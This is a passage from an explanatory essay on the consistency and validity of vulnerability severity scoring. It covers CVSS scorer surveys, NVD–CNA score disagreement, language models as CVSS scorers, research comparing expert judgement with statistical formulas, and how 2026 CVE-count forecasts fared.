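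Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI-assisted attacks have made EPSS less accurate, but there are reasons to expect some effect. EPSS draws on references, online discussion and public exploit code, which take time to accumulate, so attackers who can write an exploit within hours may strike before the model has much data. If AI also lets attackers write their own exploits easily, published code will become a weaker sign of what they will use. However, VulnCheck has found that the share of new flaws under attack is stable, which suggests that attackers remain selective.

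The new version went into service on 15 June 2026, which leaves more than five months of forecasts to check. The most useful test would measure accuracy separately for flaws in their first week after disclosure, when the model has the least information and a fast attacker gains most. The model could be accurate across all 318,000 CVEs and still fail badly on these new flaws, because most CVEs are years old and will never be attacked again.

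## Whether different scorers reach the same score

All four views depend on people describing a vulnerability in the same way. The CVSS equation can record expert opinion only if experts agree on the vector that goes into it. Analysts using SSVC also choose categories, an estimate of a break-in's probability starts from someone's reading of what the flaw allows, and EPSS uses the CVSS answers as inputs. If two competent people read the same facts and one arrives at 7.8 and the other at 9.6, the score depends partly on who assigned it.

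Two different scores can both be right if the scorers know different facts or are scoring different products that contain the same faulty code. The clearest evidence of whether scorers agree therefore comes from giving many people the same description to score.

### How 196 users answered the same questions

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four of eight real flaws under version 3.1. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because answers to the other metrics depend more on knowing the particular software. They chose flaws that practitioners argue about, so their figures are not typical rates of disagreement. But the flaws belong to common types, and most participants said they often scored similar ones.

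In the table, the answer that fits FIRST's guidance comes first. The scores assume that everyone agrees on the other seven metrics.

| Flaw | Disputed metric | Answers | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack Vector | Local 60%, Network 40% | 7.8 or 8.8 |
| Google Chrome, malicious PDF | Attack Vector | Network 70%, Local 30% | 8.8 or 7.8 |
| Banking app, intercepted connection | Attack Vector | Network 60%, Adjacent nearly 30% | 7.4 or 6.8 |
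| Cross-site scripting through a malicious link | User Interaction | Required 76%, None 24% | 6.1 or 7.2 |
| Cross-site scripting stored on the website | User Interaction | Required 58%, None 42% | 5.4 or 6.4 |

In the third and fourth rows, the one disputed answer also moves the flaw between medium and high.

Careful people can easily disagree about the two PDF flaws. Each lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer with a malicious file, which usually arrives over the internet. FIRST counts the Chrome attack as coming over the network but the Acrobat attack as local, because the Acrobat flaw is in a separate program that opens the document. The guidance for such cases is spread over several documents. The dispute over stored cross-site scripting is about whether merely visiting a page counts as user interaction, as it does in FIRST's examples.

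Scope ratings were worse, and one participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing ten coins. Wunder and colleagues compared Scope ratings for five flaws, and for each one about 60% of users chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. According to FIRST's guidance, Changed is right for the two cross-site scripting flaws and wrong for the other three. Users therefore chose Changed about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their answers carried almost no information about the flaw.

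Disagreements about two metrics can add up. For the Acrobat flaw, the combinations of Attack Vector and Scope give four scores:

- Local, Unchanged: 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8
- Local, Changed: 1.08 × (6.048 + 1.835) = 8.513, which rounds up to 8.6
- Network, Unchanged: 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8
- Network, Changed: 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.594, which rounds up to 9.6

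If users' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 16% of them would have chosen the last combination and rated the flaw critical.

Disagreements between analysts can also cancel out. The stored cross-site scripting flaw scores 5.4 if an analyst decides that visiting the page counts as user interaction and that the scope changes. It also scores 5.4 if an analyst decides that neither is true, so matching scores can hide different opinions of the flaw.

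Scorers disagree partly because many don't know the rules. About 30% of the participants had never read FIRST's documentation. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 57% included the availability of data, and only 38% gave the documented answer, the performance and operation of the affected component. Those who consulted the documents while scoring did better on the disputed metrics, but years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Together, the personal factors that Wunder and colleagues measured explained only about 12% of the variation in performance, so better training would probably reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it.

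Some people also start with the score they want and choose metric values that produce it. One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score and chose "Physical" as the attack vector to get one. The resulting CVSS vector reflects an opinion about severity and will mislead anyone who reads it as a description of the attack.

### The same people nine months later

Fifty-nine of the participants took part in the follow-up in autumn 2021. Each rescored two flaws from the first survey, mixed with two that were new to them. The 68% who gave different severity ratings are those who changed their rating of at least one repeated flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to another severity band, 27 up and 24 down.

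If every participant had a 43% chance of changing each rating, about 68% would change at least one. That matches the result, so there is no sign that a few careless people caused most of the changes.

For the follow-up, Wunder and colleagues chose ordinary vulnerabilities that had divided people in the first survey. They also included two "security deficiencies", missing precautions that don't allow an attack by themselves, such as failing to hide a web server's version number. Participants changed 25 of their 59 ratings of the ordinary vulnerabilities and 26 of their 59 ratings of the deficiencies. The instability was therefore not limited to the deficiencies, which arguably score zero under FIRST's rules.

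A scorer whose own ratings change from one occasion to the next can't reliably match other scorers. The researchers who ranked 65 vectors for Mell had the same difficulty.

### What counted as the right answer

Two earlier studies, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, treated the NVD's ratings as correct. In Holm and Afridi (2015), 384 people each used CVSS version 2 to score three vulnerabilities that were the same for everyone and seven drawn at random from the NVD. In 38% of the evaluations, the severity band differed from the NVD's.

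Allodi and others (2020) had 73 people use version 3.0 to score 30 of the 100 vulnerabilities that FIRST had used to develop the formula. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but those two groups also produced a wide range of scores. Accuracy rose with work experience, a pattern that Wunder and colleagues did not find. Allodi and others left out Scope because even members of the SIG, which had designed the metric, were still debating how to score it.

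The NVD is weak ground truth because its scores are analysts' judgements too. Holm and Afridi's 38% disagreement rate could mean that their participants were wrong 38% of the time. It could equally mean that participants and NVD analysts were each wrong about 22% of the time, mostly on different vulnerabilities.

Wunder and colleagues instead took their correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's published examples. This is a better test of whether people follow the rules, but some of the rules are conventions. If FIRST had decided that visiting a page was not user interaction, the 58% who answered "Required" for stored cross-site scripting would have been wrong.

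These surveys may also understate how consistent CVSS scoring is in practice. Participants worked alone from short descriptions, whereas at work an average of ten people take part in an assessment, and 55% of participants said colleagues always or often review their scores. Published scores are a better test of consistency in practice.

### When two organisations score the same flaw

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's CVSS 3.1 scores with those of the CNAs up to January 2025. The scores differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 CVEs that both had scored.

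That figure may be too high, because another 27,942 CVEs had a score only from the CNA. NVD analysts told the researchers that people may take the lack of an NVD score on an analysed entry as agreement. If the NVD agreed with the CNA in all those cases, the share in dispute would fall to about 37%. Some of those CVEs were probably still waiting for an analyst, so the real figure may lie between the two.

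The CNAs varied greatly in how closely they agreed with the NVD. In a typical entry, VulDB differed from the NVD on three of the eight metrics, and Samsung's mobile division differed on two. Among the 20 largest sources, Oracle agreed with the NVD most closely. Much of the disagreement was over the three damage metrics and Privileges Required. These are among the metrics that Wunder and colleagues left out of their survey because scoring them depends on knowing the software, so the metrics they included may not be the hardest to score.

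The security company Wordfence and the NVD also disagreed on the User Interaction metric for CVE-2023-7063, which put the flaw in different severity bands.

The odds of disagreement were about eight times higher when the CNA published its score first than when the NVD did. One likely reason is that a CNA scoring second can copy the NVD's score. Another is that the NVD may not have published its own score when it agreed with an existing one. In either case, the two scores are not independent opinions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

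In the statistical model of Zhang and colleagues, a typical vendor that disagrees with the NVD scores about 0.3 points lower than the NVD does. The paper reports that these vendors tend to score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure compares vendors with other CNAs. The model starts from a CNA score 1.5 points below the NVD's and adds 1.2 for vendors. The remaining gap is slight evidence that vendors play down flaws in their own products, though it could also come from vendors knowing about protections that outsiders can't see.

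Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each organisation scored similar vulnerabilities consistently. They grouped CVEs with identical descriptions, weakness types and products. Microsoft gave different vectors within 75 of 159 such groups, and the NVD did so within 62 of the same 159. Cisco was more consistent, with differences in 4 of 41 groups.

Much of this variation may be legitimate. CNA analysts explained that identical descriptions can come from templates, so two Microsoft entries may describe different flaws in the same words. But a customer who reads only the public description can't tell whether two vectors differ because the flaws differ.

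The researchers asked the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts why scores diverge. Some said a difference isn't necessarily an error. For example, a company that distributes its own version of Linux may switch on extra protection by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit there than in the original software. Different scores are then appropriate for the two products.

Older evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to CVSS. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared severity ratings of flaws in the Firefox browser from the initial bug reports, Mozilla's security team and the NVD. All three agreed on the severity level of only two of the ten flaws fixed in Firefox 77. Mozilla put two others in its top group, while the NVD put them in its lowest. The sources' different scales explain some of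 the disagreement, but a customer choosing what to patch first would still have received different advice from each.

Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between the NVD and the CNAs has improved since 2025, along with the quality of descriptions.

### Version 4.0 without Scope

No published study appears to have tested whether people score consistently under CVSS 4.0. Removing the Scope metric should help, and the new "passive" category of user interaction clearly fits stored cross-site scripting.

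Scorers must still decide where one system ends and another begins when they rate damage to other systems. VulDB always answers "none", which shows that organisations can settle on different practices. The extra answer for User Interaction also adds a distinction that scorers can disagree about. According to Zhang and colleagues, the SIG spent several meetings after the release of version 4.0 clarifying that metric, revised its guidance, and is now expanding its FAQ to cover differences in scoring. Repeating the 2020 survey under version 4.0 with the same vulnerabilities would be a straightforward way to test whether the changes worked.

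### The end of routine second opinions

All these comparisons were possible because the NVD scored flaws that CNAs had already scored. NIST stopped doing this routinely on 15 April 2026, after annual CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth of NIST told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

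NIST now prioritizes flaws that are in KEV, affect software the federal government uses, or affect software officially classed as critical. It also moved its backlog of entries published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can request a separate NVD score for a particular CVE by email.

NIST says the change will "reduce duplication of effort". That is a reasonable use of a small staff, especially when the vendor knows its product better than an analyst reading a public description. But a second score was also the main way for readers to discover that a score was in dispute. When the NVD gave 8.8 and the vendor 6.5, a customer knew to look more closely. For most new flaws, customers will now see only one score, often from the company that made the product.

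The policy also changes what a missing NVD score means. Before 2024, if the NVD analysed an entry without adding its own score, people had some reason to assume it agreed with the CNA. Now a missing score usually means that nobody at the NVD has scored the flaw. Researchers who count these entries as agreements would find a sharp rise in consistency in 2026, even if scorers disagreed as much as before.

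### Language models as scorers

AI language models can fill in a CVSS vector from a written description in seconds. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on more than 31,000 CVEs, using only their descriptions. The best, GPT-5, matched 79% of the published answers, while always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 57%. GPT-5's advantage over that baseline was large for User Interaction (89% against 63%) but negligible for Attack Complexity (84.7% against 83.9%).

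GPT-5 matched on 79% of answers, but a vector has eight answers. If its errors on different metrics were unrelated, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of CVEs. The real share is probably higher, since errors tend to occur together on poorly described flaws. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

When the researchers added the CVE identifier to the description in a smaller test, the match rate rose sharply. The models had apparently been trained on the published vectors and reproduced them. SIG members may also have relied partly on their memory of published vectors in NIST's test.

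Small models can also learn to predict the NVD's scores. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) trained a model small enough to run on a laptop on CVEs from 2022 and 2023. On 36,325 CVEs from 2024, it reproduced the NVD's whole vector 48.8% of the time and its severity band 69.9% of the time. A much simpler method based on word counts reached 44.1% and 67.1%.

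By that measure, the small model agrees with the NVD more often than the CNAs do, since at most 39% of the CVEs that Zhang and colleagues compared had matching scores. The comparison is rough because the two sets of CVEs differ. The model was trained to reproduce the NVD's scoring from 40,436 examples, so its higher agreement doesn't show that it assesses vulnerabilities better than the companies that wrote the software.

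Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. When they trained models on one organisation's scores and tested them on another's, accuracy could fall by 40%. They suggest such models may be learning how cautious an organisation is instead of how severe vulnerabilities are.

Some of the small model's errors may not be errors. The NVD scored CVE-2024-0008 at 8.8 because it judged that the attack needed a user to do something. The description does not mention a user, so the model output "None" for user interaction, which produced a score of 9.8. Dixit and colleagues concede that this output is arguably reasonable and describe the NVD's vectors as products of "fallible human judgment".

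The published CVE descriptions in these tests are short and fairly neutral, but companies often first hear of a flaw through a bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reports and usually pays more for severe flaws. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight mostly older models 240 such reports, for which the vendor and the researcher had agreed on a vector. With the best instructions, a model chose the agreed severity band 49.6% of the time, while always answering "medium" would have been right 39.2% of the time. Under every set of instructions, the models scored at least 45% of the reports too high.

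Feng and colleagues trace the high scores to three habits:

- The models treat harm that the report says could happen as harm the flaw has been shown to do.
- They take severe damage as a sign that Scope has changed. All eight did this with an example from FIRST's own specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes the computer's system files.
- They fill gaps in the report with the worst case.

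People do some of these things too. About 40% of Wunder's participants chose Changed for the Acrobat flaw, which resembles the Word example. As for the third habit, NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst when a description leaves out important facts. Feng and colleagues count this as a mistake because they read the CVSS specification as treating missing information as unknown, so a model could lose marks for doing what the NVD does.

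One of the reports Feng and colleagues studied described a website that let users change their account's email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, although the researcher who found the flaw had not claimed this. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the report to separate the observed effect from possible consequences, the same model scored it 4.2. The NVD's score was 3.5, but the score agreed on the bug bounty platform was 8.1 because the people there had counted the account takeover. Whether the model's 6.1 was too high or too low therefore depends on which human score is used as the reference. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined in this way.

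Language models could make scoring much more repeatable. A model set to choose its most probable answer should nearly always give the same answer tomorrow as today, whereas people change 43% of their severity ratings in nine months. But a model that misreads Scope will do so every time. Using several models doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, all six models differed from the published Availability rating on the same 28.7% of CVEs, and combining their answers raised overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. The researchers blame vague CVE descriptions, although some of the published ratings may also be wrong.

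NIST is already building a system of this kind. In September 2026 it presented its work on AI agents that would help add information to NVD entries, according to NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). It also invited public comments until 13 October. NIST asked which tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. It also asked whether current severity scoring systems are good enough when AI does much of the work, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

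An AI scorer could restore the second opinion that the NVD no longer routinely gives. But a model trained to reproduce old NVD scores would mostly predict the score an NVD analyst would have given, and a high match rate would show only that it did this well. Feng and colleagues propose a better test, in which several people independently score each report and explain their answers. A model's vector could then count as defensible if it fell within the range of well-argued human vectors. They know of no test set that records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report.

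## How expert judgement compares with statistical models

Even a range of well-argued vectors would show only what experts think. To test their judgement, researchers have to compare it with what later happened and with what a simple formula would have predicted from the same facts. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s, mostly with predictions about patients and students.

### Formulas against clinicians

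In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of trained people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success and whether offenders would commit more crimes. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

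In 2000, William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies. Formulas did clearly better in 63 and clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. That margin is modest, but formulas are also cheaper than clinicians.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer an explanation in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Their agreement carries weight because Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They agree that when clues are weak, statistical analysis is better than people at finding them, and a formula then uses them the same way every time. Their example is lending, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers. Few borrowers default, so no single clue reveals much. Predicting which 1.4% of vulnerabilities attackers will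 use looks like a similar problem.

### Equal weights and models of judges

Fitting a formula's weights in the usual way requires a record of outcomes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined how much worse a formula predicts when its weights come from another source. He put all the inputs on a common scale and compared several sources of weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes for four of the tasks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows how well the fitted weights did on new cases.

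| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

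The first row comes from Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study of 29 clinicians, who judged from eleven personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg built a model of each clinician by estimating how much weight they gave to each score, then used those weights to make the same predictions. The model was more accurate than the clinician in 26 of 29 cases.

The model did better than the clinician, even though it contains only what the clinician put there, because people often judge the same case differently on different days and the model doesn't. The gain was small here, from 0.28 to 0.31 on average.

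In the other columns, random weights with only their signs fixed in advance did about as well as weights copied from the judges, and equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which factors to consider and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them.

Exact weights matter less than one might expect, because different weightings of the same inputs give similar results. Suppose two unrelated inputs, X and Y, vary by the same amount. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is then (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²), or 0.8. Even so, if both inputs follow a bell curve, the two formulas rank about one pair of cases in five in opposite orders.

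### A model of one analyst

In an invented example, an analyst rates eight flaws from 0 to 10 for how likely attackers are to use them. For each flaw, the analyst knows whether attack code is public and whether anyone can reach the flaw over the internet.

| Flaw | Public code | Internet access | Analyst's rating | Model of the analyst | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 9 | 7.5 | 2 |
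| B | Yes | Yes | 6 | 7.5 | 2 |
| C | Yes | No | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| D | Yes | No | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| E | No | Yes | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| F | No | Yes | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| G | No | No | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| H | No | No | 3 | 2 | 0 |

This analyst rates flaws with public code 6.75 on average and those without it 2.75, so public code adds 4 points. By the same method, internet access adds 1.5. The model is therefore 2 points, plus 4 for public code and 1.5 for internet access.

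The analyst rated D above B, even though B has public code too and is also open to the internet. A team with time for two repairs would choose A and D if it followed the ratings, but A and B if it followed either formula. If attackers go on to use A and B, the team that followed the ratings will have left B unrepaired.

The analyst may have had a reason for the low rating, though. If hardly anyone runs the software that contains B, the rating reflected real knowledge that the model didn't use. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict another visit, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. However, people often see exceptions where there are none. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who could overrule a formula usually did so too often, and would have been more accurate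 if they had just followed it.

### Objections to the comparisons

Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none did better than the formula fitted to outcomes. This evidence doesn't support the critics who often told Dawes that the studies had used the wrong experts.

A better objection is that the teachers' ratings used as the outcome in the last row of Dawes's table are themselves opinions, so the winning formula was predicting what other experts would think. The judges in that row were an admissions committee, and their 0.19 is based on only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted. A committee's judgement will look worse when the applicants it rejected are left out of the test.

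William Remus and L. O. Jenicke objected that a correlation does not reflect how much harm different mistakes cause. This matters in security, where missing a flaw that attackers use can do far more harm than making an unnecessary repair. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best few from a list, for which a good ranking is enough. His reply applies to a patching queue, but not to a decision about whether to shut down a hospital's network.

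The results can also depend on how researchers prepare the inputs. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than statistical models of their judgements (72%). Goldberg then rescaled some financial ratios whose values were skewed, and the models did better than 72% of the officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

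Kahneman and Klein make the most important qualification, which is that most of the tasks in Grove's review were noisy or very complex. The results therefore show that people do worse than formulas when clues are weak, not that experts are incompetent in general. People usually find clues that are simple and reliable.

### What this implies for CVSS

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished formulas fitted to outcomes from formulas fitted to human judgements. The developers of EPSS fitted it to recorded attacks, while the SIG fitted the CVSS version 3 equation to its own members' opinions. CVSS is therefore closer to Goldberg's models of clinicians than to the formulas that beat the clinicians by the widest margin.

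Goldberg's result gives the equation some support. The members of NIST's panel often disagreed, probably in part through carelessness, whereas the equation always gives the same score to the same vector. If the SIG's shared opinion tracks real damage, the equation should track that damage better than a single member scoring by intuition. But the equation also reproduces any errors the members share. If they all underrate the harm of a stopped service, its scores for that harm will be too low.

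The equation also removes inconsistency only from how the inputs are combined. The inputs to CVSS are themselves judgements, which Wunder's participants often changed within nine months, whereas Goldberg's inputs were test scores, which were the same whoever read them.

Dawes describes a study of cancer patients that closely resembles the case of CVSS. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 people with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The rating did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features did when the psychologist Hillel Einhorn combined them in a formula fitted to survival times. EPSS treats CVSS similarly, using analysts' answers as inputs but not the score.

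Defenders of CVSS can reply that severity has no measurable outcome equivalent to survival time. Dawes considered this situation, using the example of a university that wants to admit students who will have fulfilling careers. The university can't measure that at admission, but it can still add up grades, test scores and references, because a better result on each presumably indicates a better candidate. CVSS meets a similar condition, because a worse answer never lowers the score. This is a good reason to use some formula, but it doesn't justify the SIG's particular weights, since equal weights would also meet the condition.

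Dawes's best example of such a formula comes from Denver, where the police wanted a new bullet in 1974 and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and ballistics experts how well each bullet did those things. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them. All but eight bullets were clearly inferior to another, so any weights would have led to one of those eight. The designers of CVSS can't avoid the choice of weights in this way, because the order of most pairs of vectors depends on it.

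A simple way to test how much the SIG's weights contribute would be to give every metric equal weight, rank the 66 vectors in NIST's study, and see whether the result matched the panel about as well as CVSS does. If it did, constants such as 8.22 would add very little. Mell and colleagues did not report that comparison.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied a similar test to people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

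On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts were no better at long-range forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task more than the people, because large historical events are too complex to predict years ahead. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

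Results were different for shorter-range forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast the answers to about 500 questions on world events, most of which were settled within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, with or without about an hour of training in probability. The training improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

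The project's combined forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Each year the project placed the best 2% of its forecasters in teams of "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, which would be very unlikely by luck alone.

In this project, people supplied the estimates and a formula combined them, much as Dawes would have advised, so the result does not show that judgement beats formulas. Like Cooke's method, the formula gave more weight to people with better records. It also pushed the combined probability away from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 85%. The reasoning was that each forecaster has only part of the available information.

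A security team could copy the tournament's design fairly easily by asking its analysts to forecast whether attackers will use a given flaw within 30 days, then checking the forecasts against records of attacks, though these are imperfect. CVSS scorers never make such forecasts, so they build up no record that would show who is good at it.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now enter the same contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, runs a test called ForecastBench. Its questions are all about future events, so a model can't have memorised the answers, as some apparently had with CVSS vectors.

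In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2025 had similar results. A system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants, ahead of most of the humans but behind the best. Today's leading models are far more capable than those of 2025, so they may well have closed the gap.

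Forecasting results on world events may not apply to vulnerabilities, where the best benchmark is a specialised model like EPSS rather than a person. A useful trial would collect exploitation probabilities for the same new flaws from a language model, a panel of analysts and EPSS on the day of disclosure, then check them a month later against which flaws had been exploited.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

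Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuitive judgement, however confident the expert feels. There must be regular cues that point to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in intensive care could sometimes tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests showed it, because infected babies look slightly different and the tests soon showed whether the nurses were right. Stock pickers have neither regular cues to rely on nor the kind of practice needed to learn them.

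One person can meet the conditions for some tasks and fail them for others. Kahneman and Klein cite auditors, who tend to be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and less good at spotting fraud. Vulnerability scoring divides in a similar way:

| Task | Regular cues | Prompt, clear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a reported flaw is real | Strong | Yes, if the analyst tries the attack |
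| Answering the CVSS questions | Fairly strong | Mostly from other scorers |
| Ranking flaws by severity | Unknown | None |
| Predicting attacks in the next month | Weak | Possible, but patchy |
| Estimating a rare, very large loss | Weak | Almost none |

The first task resembles the nurse's, because software usually behaves the same way twice and an analyst learns within minutes if an attack fails. An expert who has tested hundreds of flaws therefore deserves a good deal of trust when judging what a new one allows an attacker to do.

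Answering the CVSS questions draws on the same knowledge, but analysts who work from a written description seldom test their answers, and the feedback they get is each other's opinions. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares VulDB's answers with NIST's one by one. For CVE-2026-8112, VulDB rated all three kinds of damage Low, while NIST rated them High because the description listed no limiting factors. VulDB's answers give a score of 6.3 and NIST's give 8.8. VulDB can learn from such comments to score more like NIST, but they don't show which was right about the damage.

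Predicting attacks, like detecting fraud, depends on what other people choose to do. The clues are weak, and few analysts check their predictions a month later. Kahneman and Klein would expect a formula to do better than experts under these conditions, and EPSS does predict attacks better than the Base score. An analyst who understands a flaw may feel as sure about what attackers will do as about the flaw itself. Kahneman calls this unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity".

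Feedback can also mislead when experts' own actions affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A security team that always fixes critical flaws first will rarely suffer a break-in through one of them, even if attackers were never interested in those flaws, so the lack of break-ins doesn't show whether the scores were right.

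Kahneman and Klein also list five conditions for using a formula: confidence in the choice of inputs, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. A formula for severity has no reliable and measurable outcome to predict. Forecasts of attacks meet that condition fairly well, but changing circumstances could make their formulas obsolete.

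### FIRST's forecast for 2026

This year provided a hard test of that last condition. On 11 February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), the figures came from a new statistical model based on past CVE records and publication trends.

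The interval's limits are almost exactly half and double the median, so it is uneven in absolute terms but nearly symmetric in proportion. A year earlier, FIRST gave a much narrower range, predicting 45,505 entries for 2025, give or take 4,363. The actual total of 48,150 fell inside that range.

Three counts together show how quickly conditions changed. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives the total to the end of April, the public tracker Zero Day Clock gives the total to the end of August, and Cornelißen reports CVE.ICU's count on the morning of 14 November. The trackers differ slightly, so rates calculated from them are approximate.

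| Period in 2026 | New CVEs | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 20,293 | 169 |
| May to August | 37,590 | 306 |
| 1 September to 13 November | 39,781 | 538 |

At the pace of the first four months, the year would have ended with about 62,000 entries, very close to FIRST's median. Gamblin reported in May that the count was already 46% above the forecast, but that comparison uses a February total of 43,757, not FIRST's published median.

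Gamblin then retrained a forecasting model on data up to the end of April. It predicted 65,632 entries for the year, with 5,736 in September and 5,784 in October. The actual rate that autumn was about 16,000 a month. The newer data did not help much because the biggest change came after April. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that in September the count also passed a FIRST forecast of 66,000.

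Expert judgement did only a little better. Gamblin attributed most of the early growth to two CNAs, GitHub and VulnCheck. GitHub had 4,313 entries, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, largely because it gave CVE numbers to flaws it had already published. VulnCheck had 837, up from 26. Gamblin expected GitHub's growth to level off. AI tools had found less than 1% of the new entries at that point, but Gamblin predicted that they would matter much more in the second half of the year.

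This was a real broken-leg case, because Gamblin spotted a fact about the future that the past counts did not contain. But an expert can see that a trend will change without knowing by how much, and the advice to security teams was still to plan for 5,800 to 6,200 new entries a month.

FIRST's wide interval has held up best. Computer Weekly (2026) reported in February that FIRST considered a total of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". If the forecast is lognormal, as its limits suggest, it implied about a 10% chance of a total above 100,000. At the autumn pace, the count would pass the upper limit of 117,673 between about 16 and 21 December and end the year near 123,000, though a slowdown over Christmas could keep it below the limit.

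One year isn't enough to show whether statistical forecasts of CVE numbers are better than human ones, and nobody appears to have collected experts' probabilities in February for comparison. It does show the risk of forecasting a narrow range. If FIRST had used the same margin of about 10% as in 2025, its range would have ended near 65,000, and the count would have passed that in September. A range from half to double the median is little help to a manager deciding how many people to hire, but the narrower forecasts that would have helped were wrong.

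## Whether severity is a quantity that can be known

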